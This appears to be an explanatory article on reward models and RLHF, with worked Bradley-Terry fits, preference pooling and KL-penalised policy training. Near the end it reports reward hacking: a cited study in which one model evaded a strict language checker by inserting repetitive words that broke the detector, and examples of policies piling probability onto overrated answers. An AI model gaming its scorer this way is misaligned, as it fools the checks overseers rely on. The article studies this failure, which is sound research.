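# Reward models: learning to predict human preference, and how rewarding a score differs from penalising errors

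## What a reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the score, which predicts how much people will prefer that output to others for the same prompt. Developers use the score mainly to train a second model, which will write answers for users. The combined method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

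Researchers had fitted reward functions to human ratings in simple settings for some years before 2017. That year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, applied the idea to large neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played video games. Other researchers soon applied it to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. The method is now a standard part of post-training, which turns a model trained on web text into a usable assistant.

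### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A language model therefore defines a distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and two runs on the same prompt can give different texts.

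The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training changes the parameters to improve some measure of how well the model is doing. A program computes the gradient of this measure, which is how fast it would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. The program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the measure, and repeats the process with new data. The steps lower the measure if it is a loss, which is how wrong a prediction is, and raise it if it is a reward, which is how good a judge finds an output.

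Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but often fails to answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when prompted with "What is the capital of France?", continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as though completing a list of quiz questions. Helping a user is a different objective from predicting web text, so it needs further training.

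The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The example answer to each prompt, called the target, is often written by a hired writer and nowadays often by another model. The program runs the model over the prompt and the target, reads the probability the model gave each token of the target, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as the loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss on it is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. Adding up the losses over the tokens gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. Lambert explains that the loss function is the same as in the earlier training on web text, but the data is different and the prompt's own tokens are usually left out of the sum, because developers want a model that answers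 questions rather than one that predicts them.

The model writes nothing of its own during this process. The target stays fixed, and training only makes it more probable.

### Training on a score

In reward training, a model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from target answers. The model samples an answer from its own distribution, something scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle then repeats with new answers sampled from the updated distribution.

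In this setting the language model is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the whole answer usually counts as one action with one score. Nothing marks which words contributed to the score, so the algorithm has to work that out statistically from many answers with different scores.

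Lambert's introductory example of reinforcement learning is a thermostat. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials the algorithm reinforces the choices that came before a reward, until the heater runs when the room is cold and stays off when it is warm. The reward here is a one-line rule, and in a video game the score can serve as the reward. For some tasks, though, nobody can write such a rule.

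### Why the score has to come from people, and why it cannot come from them directly

Many tasks have no single right answer to use as a target. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two quite different poems. Neither poem can be checked against a correct answer, as a reply to a question about who is president can. A reader can only say which poem is better, and readers will differ.

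One could still collect good poems or summaries and use each as a training target, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose a target summary contains the words "frightened" and "Tuesday", and the model gives each a probability of 0.1 because it gives higher probability to "scared" and "Thursday" respectively. The loss on the two words is identical, although only "Thursday" would make the summary false. The objective also pushes the model to give probability to every example in the collection, including the poor ones.

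Writing a formula for quality is no easier. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward behaviour that satisfies it without scrambling the egg properly. For text, engineers have long used automatic measures that compare an output with a reference written by a person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists the standard measure for translation as one of several poor proxies that give degenerate results when a model is trained directly on them.

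Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that this fails in some cases, such as yes-or-no questions, where anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct could have answered the question themselves. But they argue that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than constructing one.

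That is plausible for a poem or a recipe. It is much less certain for a long proof or a summary of a document the judge has not read, where the judge may prefer a wrong answer because it is better written. Leike and colleagues expect some domains to be too complex for people to evaluate unaided, and they propose using models trained in this way to help people judge the next models.

People are too slow to supply the reward themselves, even where they judge well. Christiano and colleagues called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for their systems, which needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Language models pose a similar problem. If a training run produces a million answers and one person takes a minute to judge each, the judging takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The next run would need the same amount of work again, because a changed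 policy writes different answers.

A reward model is a network that learns to predict people's judgements. People first judge a limited number of outputs, typically tens of thousands for a language model. Once trained on these judgements, the network can score as many new outputs as the training run produces.

### The three steps

Stiennon and colleagues describe the procedure as a cycle of three steps, and most later systems follow the same plan.

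1. Collect comparisons. Raters, the people who judge the outputs, see a prompt with two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer. For a pair, the developers store the prompt with one output marked as chosen and the other as rejected.
2. Fit the reward model. Developers usually start from a language model and give it a new final layer that returns a single number. They then train it to score the chosen output above the rejected one, with a loss built on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how differences in score translate into probabilities of being preferred.
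3. Train the policy against the reward model. The policy, normally a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, answers a stream of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A deduction from the reward usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it began.

Sources divide the same work into steps differently. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also give three steps, but they begin with supervised fine-tuning and treat collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model as one step. Developers can also repeat the process by having raters compare outputs from the new policy and training a new reward model on these comparisons.

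A comparison shows only that one output was judged better than another, and both may be poor or wrong. The score predicts the preferences of a particular group, not those of people in general. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers. Leike and colleagues call the question of whose preferences should count obviously important, but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

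Splitting the job between two networks has practical advantages besides saving human time. Leike and colleagues describe it as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. If a finished policy behaves badly, its developers can check whether the reward model gives high scores to bad answers, or whether it scores answers well but the policy has not yet learned to produce high-scoring ones. They can also keep the reward model and switch to a better learning algorithm. The drawback is that the policy trains on a prediction of human judgement, including any errors in that prediction. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, therefore calls reward models proxy objectives.

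### Other uses of the score

A reward model's score is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. This method doesn't change any parameters, but it takes more computation because the model has to write four answers to deliver one. Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of chat products often use techniques of this kind.

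Rejection sampling starts the same way but then uses the best answers as training data. Developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones, and run supervised fine-tuning on them. The reward model's scores determine which texts become targets, and the training again penalises the language model for assigning those texts low probability.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering as another use of reward models. A developer can use one to score a large collection of examples of uneven quality and discard the weakest.

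Some training now uses no reward model. When a program can check the result, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or code that must pass a test, developers can use the outcome of the check as the reward. Other methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring network. Malik and colleagues acknowledge reports that these simpler methods work better in many cases, whereas Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still performs slightly better.

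### Which of the two models has the incentive

The standard reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning and never receives a reward itself, though its name often leads newcomers to think otherwise. Each comparison has a right answer, the output that the rater chose, and the loss grows as the model gives that output a lower probability. Stiennon and colleagues say that they train theirs "via supervised learning". Christiano and colleagues minimise a cross-entropy loss, the same minus-log-probability penalty that supervised fine-tuning applies to tokens. This training does not favour high scores as such. A reward model that gave every output the same very high score would be useless, because equal scores mean predicting a 50% chance for each output in every comparison.

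Training pushes only the policy towards high scores. In the usual pipeline for language models, the reward model is trained first, and its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues trained both networks at the same time, but the reward model still learned from the raters' comparisons and the policy from the predicted rewards. "Incentive" is shorthand for this process, in which the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected score, whether the score rises because the answers improved or because the reward model mistakenly rates them too highly.

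Supervised fine-tuning and training a policy with a reward model differ in where the judged text comes from and whether there is a fixed answer to compare it with. Minimising a loss and maximising a reward are equivalent, because a reward is formally a loss with its sign changed. If a loss is multiplied by −1 and the result is maximised, every parameter update is the same as before. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore be described as maximising a reward equal to the log probability of the target, and the policy's training as minimising a loss equal to minus the score.

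## Fitting scores to comparisons, worked by hand

The loss that trains a standard reward model comes from a statistical model of contests, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a positive number, its strength, and assumes that a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A competitor of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. For a reward model, the competitors are answers to the same prompt, and an answer wins when a rater chooses it.

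Strengths have to be positive, whereas a neural network's output can be any number. Lambert gives the usual remedy, which is to write each strength as p = e^r and call r the score. Substituting this, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i), gives

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r_i − r_j, written σ(r_i − r_j). It turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 3 becomes 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

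Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise. The loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where log is the natural logarithm. The penalty has the same form as in supervised fine-tuning.

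The logarithm is essential because it makes the scores reflect how often raters prefer one response to another, not just which one they usually prefer. Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the raters' choices is a different problem from maximising the average log probability. Suppose raters prefer A to B in 8 comparisons out of 10, and the model gives A a probability P of winning. The average probability of their choices is 0.8P + 0.2(1 − P), which is highest at P = 1, so the model would learn to be certain that A wins. The average log probability is highest at P = 0.8, because the logarithm heavily penalises a P near 1 in the two comparisons that B won.

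*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

### How far each comparison moves the scores

If d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the derivative of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). A training step therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model had given to the rejected answer being preferred.

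| Score difference d | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss | Size of the push, 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A comparison that the model already predicts correctly with 95% confidence hardly changes the model, but if it is equally confident and wrong, the push is about twenty times as large. This concentrates training on the model's mistakes. However, when a rater clicks the wrong button, the loss is the same as if the model had made a real error, so mislabelled comparisons pull hardest on a model that is otherwise right. The push never exceeds 1, which limits the damage from any single comparison.

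### Three answers and 31 comparisons

Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt. A beats B 8 to 2, B beats C 6 to 2, and A beats C 12 to 1.

All three scores start at zero, so the model predicts 50% for every comparison, and the loss on each is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. A has 20 wins and 3 losses, so its net push is 17 × 0.5 = 8.5 upwards. B has 8 wins and 10 losses, for a net push of 1 downwards. C has 3 wins and 18 losses, for a net push of 7.5 downwards. With a step size of 0.1, the new scores are 0.85 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.75 for C. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.446.

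The total push on an answer is its actual number of wins minus the number the model predicts. After the first step, the model predicts that A will win about 18 of its 23 comparisons. A won 20, so the total push on it falls from 8.5 to about 2, and the next step is smaller. The scores stop changing when every answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

In this example the solution is exact. Strengths of 12, 3 and 1 give A a probability of 12/15 = 0.8 against B and 12/13 against C, and give B a probability of 3/4 against C. These are exactly the proportions in the data. Taking logarithms gives the scores:

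- r_A = ln 12 = 2.48
- r_B = ln 3 = 1.10
- r_C = 0

The scores fit exactly only because the results happen to be consistent. Odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 12 to 1 for A over C, and A did beat C by 12 to 1. If A had beaten C by only 9 to 4, no three scores would have reproduced all the results, and training would have produced scores that fit them only approximately.

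Even with an exact fit, the average loss is 0.420, because some loss remains whenever raters disagree. Raters chose A over B in eight of ten comparisons, and the model predicts A with 80% probability, so the average loss on these comparisons is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. Moving the scores further apart would reduce the loss on the eight choices of A but increase the loss on the two choices of B by more. If the model predicted A with 99% probability, the average loss on these comparisons would be 0.93.

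Disagreement limits accuracy in the same way. Ranking A above B above C agrees with 26 of the 31 choices, or 84%, and no set of scores can do better. Developers usually report held-out accuracy, which is how often the model gives the chosen answer the higher score on comparisons it wasn't trained on. A held-out accuracy of 75% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often the raters agree.

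### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to all three scores doesn't change the differences between them, so it changes no prediction and no loss. Setting r_C to zero was therefore arbitrary, and a score of 2.48 has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Zhao proves the stronger result that one can add a different constant for every prompt without changing any of the predicted preferences. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices contain no information about whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

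The label also leaves out the reasons for a choice. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question prefers the cautious one to a shorter one that omits an important warning. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same rater would prefer. The model has to infer this from many other comparisons, and it extrapolates where the data has none.

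Unanimous comparisons cause a different problem. If A had beaten B by 10 to 0, every increase in the difference between their scores would reduce the loss, from 0.007 at a difference of 5 to 0.00005 at 10. No difference is best, so training would push the two scores apart for as long as it continued. Preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every such pair unanimous.

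Regularisation, a penalty on large values, stops this growth. For example, adding 0.01 × d² to the loss on each of the ten comparisons makes the difference settle at about 2.8, which corresponds to a 94% chance for A. Stopping training early also limits the growth. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train a reward model for only one pass over the data, which leaves little opportunity for its predicted probabilities to approach 100%.

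The choice of pairs matters too. Near certainty, a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in score. A 99% probability of being preferred corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, and 99.9% to a difference of 6.9. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) concludes from its error analysis that raters should compare answers of fairly similar quality. But pairs can also be too similar. In simulations where both answers to each prompt were of middling quality, the reward models were often of little use. Comparing answers to different prompts improved the models considerably.

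### From separate scores to a network

The worked example gave each answer a separate score, but this does not scale. Sun and colleagues contrast preference data with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its 130 chatbots shared 1.7 million comparisons, so each took part in more than 26,000 on average. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison, so N answers give only about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N. Separate scores also cannot be used to judge new answers, which a reward model has to do.

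The solution is to compute each competitor's score from its features. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to a 1973 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that made the score a weighted sum of known features. For example, a sports analyst can use a team's line-up and funding to estimate its strength before its first match. A reward model also computes scores from features, but it learns those features from text.

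For each token, the original language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which represents the text up to that point. The model's last layer turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities. Developers replace this layer with one that computes a single weighted sum of the hidden state. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, this replaces about 524 million weights with 4,096.

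The new layer reads the hidden state at the last token, usually a special token that marks the end of the text. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can depend on the whole prompt and answer.

For each comparison, the program runs the network on the prompt with the chosen answer, then with the rejected answer, using the same weights. It subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's to get d, then computes the loss. The update moves the weights in the direction that raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, scaled by 1 − σ(d). Because the network uses the same weights for every answer, the update also affects the scores of other answers it represents in a similar way. Later systems vary the loss, for example to use a choice among four answers, a full ranking or the strength of a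 preference.

The network scores each answer separately, so an answer gets the same score whatever it is compared with. This is convenient when a policy needs a reward for a single answer. It also builds the assumption of a single scale into the architecture.

### Testing the assumptions

Sun and colleagues give conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula would describe human raters. They assume that every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. Across randomly drawn raters, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Using the normal distribution instead gives a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which makes similar predictions, so the exact curve matters less than the assumptions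 of a single scale and interchangeable raters.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 8 to 2, every answer has ten wins and ten losses. When the scores are equal, all the pushes cancel, so training leaves them equal. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, with a loss of 0.693. A plain table of the three results would predict 80% for the winner of each pair, with a loss of 0.500. No scores can represent this cycle, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A larger network does not help as long as it scores each answer separately.

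Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that real preferences can become intransitive in this way when the choice is complex. A person weighing accuracy, brevity and tone may give most weight to a different quality in each pair. Combining votes from several raters can also produce a cycle, even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Lambert adds that preferences drift, even during labelling, and depend on how the question is framed.

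Disagreement between groups is probably the more common problem. Suppose six raters out of ten always prefer a short answer and four always prefer a detailed one. The fit gives the short answer a lead of ln 1.5 = 0.41. It would give the same lead if all ten raters were nearly indifferent and each picked the short answer 60% of the time. Giving everyone the short answer matters little if the raters are nearly indifferent, but if they are split, four in ten get an answer they never prefer. The Bradley-Terry loss treats this kind of disagreement as noise, though Lambert lists whether it is noise or signal as an open question.

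Pooling can even reverse a majority. Suppose three raters rank the answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, and each rater compares every pair once. X beats both Y and Z by 3 to 2, so a majority prefers X to each of them. But Y beats Z by 5 to 0, so Y has seven wins in total and X has six. When all pairs get equally many comparisons, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins. With Z fixed at zero, X scores 1.24 and Y scores 1.55. The model predicts that Y beats X 58% of the time, although Y won only 40% of their comparisons and would have scored below X if the raters had never seen Z.

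Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives more points to candidates higher on their list. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports several recent papers that make this connection and describe the pooled reward model as a hidden social choice rule. The rule can be reasonable. Nobody ranks Y last, and for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, an option that all users find acceptable may be better than one that two-fifths of them rank last. But the developers may never have chosen the rule, and its outcome depends on which other answers happened to be in the data.

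Rawat also presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) in which a Bradley-Terry fit contradicts a unanimous preference. In their construction, a score is a weighted sum of two features, and two of the answers, c and c′, are nearly identical. Every rater prefers c′ to c, but the larger differences among the other answers largely determine the two weights, and those weights give c the higher score. This happens because the answers share weights. If every answer had its own score and every pair had equally many comparisons, c′ would always score higher because it would have more wins. A real network also shares weights between answers, but it has far more than two weights, so the theorem shows a risk but not how often it occurs.

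One remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each user instead of pooling everyone's comparisons. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) does this with Bradley-Terry models, in experiments with simulated robots and up to 100 scripted users who prefer different speeds and styles of movement. The approach needs enough comparisons from every user, and Kim and Choi find that some users' reward models are much harder to train a policy against than others. Other proposals keep one policy but openly choose a rule for combining preferences, such as improving the result for the worst-served group. No rule will satisfy everyone, and Lambert notes that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a few basic fairness conditions all at once.

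### Whether ranking needs the Bradley-Terry model

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model is sufficient for a good reward model but not necessary. If a score is meant to pick the best answer, it only has to rank the answers correctly. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order would therefore select the same answer. Doubling or cubing all the scores, for example, would change the predicted probabilities but not the answer selected.

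"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" tests a simpler method that drops the pairing. It splits each comparison into two examples, labelling the chosen answer a win and the rejected answer a loss. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from one answer at a time, and its log-odds serve as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, each reward model was used to select the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally selected better answers than the Bradley-Terry models, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

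Sun and colleagues simulated the raters in these experiments using existing reward models, with errors generated by the logistic function. The simulated raters therefore had a single scale and no cyclic preferences, so the results do not show how either method handles people who violate those assumptions. The trained reward models were also small and used features from language models that stayed fixed during training.

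The argument about order is convincing for best-of-N selection, but weaker for reinforcement learning, where the policy maximises an average score. Suppose one style produces A and C equally often, while another always produces B. With the scores from the worked example, the first style averages 1.24 and the second 1.10, so training favours the first. If B's score were 2 instead, the order of the answers would be the same, but training would favour the second style. The gaps between scores therefore affect what the policy learns, and the Bradley-Terry loss at least bases those gaps on how often raters preferred one answer to another.

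*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a more general approach, in which the reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. It needs no new output layer, because it uses the language model's own probabilities for the nine digits. The predicted chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of that chance. The formula would reduce to Bradley-Terry if ratings could take any value and the difference between the two answers' ratings followed a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, centred on the difference between two fixed scores.

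Other distributions can represent things that a single score cannot. If an answer divides raters, its score distribution can have one peak at 2 and another at 8. These distributions can also represent a mild cycle of preferences. If A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. In a test on one 32-billion-parameter model, going back to the standard Bradley-Terry loss lowered benchmark results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

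A comparison still records only which answer won, so the data may not show whether a 60% preference comes from two opposed groups or from a slight preference that everyone shares. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds labels of good, normal or bad to some of the training data. These labels tie the ratings to absolute quality but do not identify groups of raters. The method calculates the reward by averaging the nine ratings, weighted by their probabilities. An answer that half the raters would give a 2 and half an 8 therefore gets a reward of 5, the same as an answer that everyone would rate 5.

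## Penalising errors and rewarding scores, compared on one example

The answers A, B and C from the earlier example have fitted scores of ln 12 = 2.48, ln 3 = 1.10 and 0. A policy now has to answer the same prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it can give only these three answers. It starts with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C.

Training does not adjust these probabilities directly. The network outputs a raw number for each option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

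p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C))

Raising one answer's logit makes that answer more probable and all the others less probable. A real language model computes logits for tokens rather than whole answers, but the formulas have the same form.

### One step of each kind of training

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target. Suppose a writer's example answer, or demonstration, is B. The loss is −log p_B = 0.69. By the softmax formula, log p_B equals z_B minus the logarithm of the sum e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C). The derivative of log p_B is therefore 1 − p_B with respect to B's own logit and −p_i with respect to each other logit:

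change in z_i = (1 if i is the demonstrated answer, otherwise 0) − p_i

This gives −0.2 for A, +0.5 for B and −0.3 for C. Raters prefer A to B four times out of five, but A becomes less probable because the only information in the loss is that the writer produced B.

Reward training has no demonstration. It raises the policy's average score, which starts at 0.2 × 2.48 + 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.05. A small rise in z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Multiplying each of these changes by the answer's score and adding them up gives

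change in z_i = p_i × (r_i − average score)

An answer's logit rises if its score is above the policy's current average and falls if it is below. The table shows both updates and the probabilities after one step of size 1.

| Answer | Score | Start | Change from demonstrating B | Result | Change from reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.48 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 | +0.29 | 0.27 |
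| B | 1.10 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 | +0.03 | 0.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.22 |

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, derive the same two formulas for a simple classifier.

The reward formula sums over every possible answer, which is impossible to compute for a real language model. A policy gradient algorithm estimates the sum from samples. It draws an answer from the policy, computes the update that would make that answer more probable, and multiplies the update by a number that measures how good the answer was. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes all policy gradient algorithms as variations on this product. The update is the same as in supervised training, except that the model's own answer replaces the demonstration.

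Multiplying by the raw score gives the right update on average, but individual updates vary a lot. Algorithms therefore usually multiply by the advantage, which is the score minus an estimate of the average score. If the policy samples C, the advantage is 0 − 1.05 = −1.05, and the update is +0.21 for A, +0.52 for B and −0.73 for C. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which many early systems used, estimates the average with another large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for reasoning tasks, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the estimate.

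### Where the training ends

Suppose 100 writers answer the prompt, and 30 write A, 60 write B and 10 write C. The average supervised update for each answer is the share of writers who chose it minus the policy's probability for it. The update is zero when the two are equal, so the policy ends at the writers' frequencies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average loss is still 0.90 at that point because the writers disagree.

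Reward training without any restraint produces a different result. A scores above the average as long as the policy gives any probability to B or C, so A's logit keeps rising and its probability approaches 1. Raters chose B over A in two comparisons out of ten, but the trained policy almost never writes B. The reward model recorded this disagreement as a difference between two scores, and maximising the average score discards it.

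Developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference model. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each answer, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, then average over the answers that the policy writes. The quantity to maximise becomes

average of r − β × KL(policy, reference)

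where β sets the weight of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r_i − β log(p_i / ref_i) to have the same value for every answer, where ref_i is the reference model's probability. Solving for p_i gives

p_i = ref_i × e^(r_i/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref_i × e^(r_i/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

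With β = 1, the factor e^(r_i) is the answer's Bradley-Terry strength of 12, 3 or 1. Multiplying each answer's original probability by its strength gives 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing by their sum of 4.2 gives the new probabilities, 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07. Halving β squares the strengths, which raises A's probability to 0.86.

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, also the reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
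| Supervised, on the 100 demonstrations | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Reward, no KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Reward, β = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Reward, β = 1, C wrongly scored 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

### When the reward model is wrong about one answer

The last row shows what happens if the reward model scores C at 4 instead of 0. C's product becomes 0.3 × e^4 = 16.4, which is 81% of the new total. During training, the average predicted score rises from 2.25 to 3.61, while the average correct score falls from 1.05 to 0.38. The KL penalty only limits how much the policy gains from the error. Lowering β to 0.5 would raise C's share to 96%.

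A wrong demonstration does much less damage. If one of the 100 writers mistakenly submits C instead of B, the trained policy gives C one percentage point more probability and B one point less.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to reward training. One mislabelled pair of answers among many also moves a reward model only slightly. An error of 4 points would need a systematic cause, such as raters who are regularly fooled or an answer unlike any in the data. Systematic errors harm supervised fine-tuning too. If every writer believes the same falsehood, for example, the policy learns to state it.

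The two methods differ more clearly when the error affects only a few answers. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally good answers, each with a probability of 1%, and the reward model overrates one of them by 5 points. The average error over the reference model's answers is only 0.05. After training at β = 1, the overrated answer has a probability of 60%, and the average error over the policy's answers is 3. If the reward model had underrated that answer by 5 points, the policy would have lost only one good answer out of 100. Reward training therefore shifts probability towards overrated answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning weights errors by how often they occur.

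A scorer that is too strict can also distort a policy if the policy can get around it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model kept answering in English but inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to fail.

### Other differences between the two methods

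Training on a demonstration moves the policy in the same direction until the policy reproduces it. In reward training, how an answer's logit changes depends on what else the policy writes. B's logit rises in the first step because its score of 1.10 is just above the average of 1.05. After that step the average is 1.23, so B's logit starts to fall even though its score is still 1.10.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach an answer that the model would almost never write. If A's starting probability were 0.001, one demonstration of A would raise its logit by 0.999, while the reward update would raise it by about 0.002. The reward update is small because the policy would sample A about once in a thousand attempts, and it can learn from A's high score only after producing A. Reward training, however, scores the policy's own mistakes, which may never occur in the writers' texts.

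A loss has a known lower bound, which is zero in general and 0.90 for the 100 writers. A reward model's last layer is a weighted sum, so its score has no built-in maximum. For any given set of scores, the KL penalty limits the training objective to a maximum of β log Z. With the correct scores and β = 1, this maximum is ln 4.2 = 1.44, which is an average score of 1.81 minus a penalty of 0.38. When the reward model overrates C, the maximum rises to 3.01, so a worse reward model can produce a better value of the objective.

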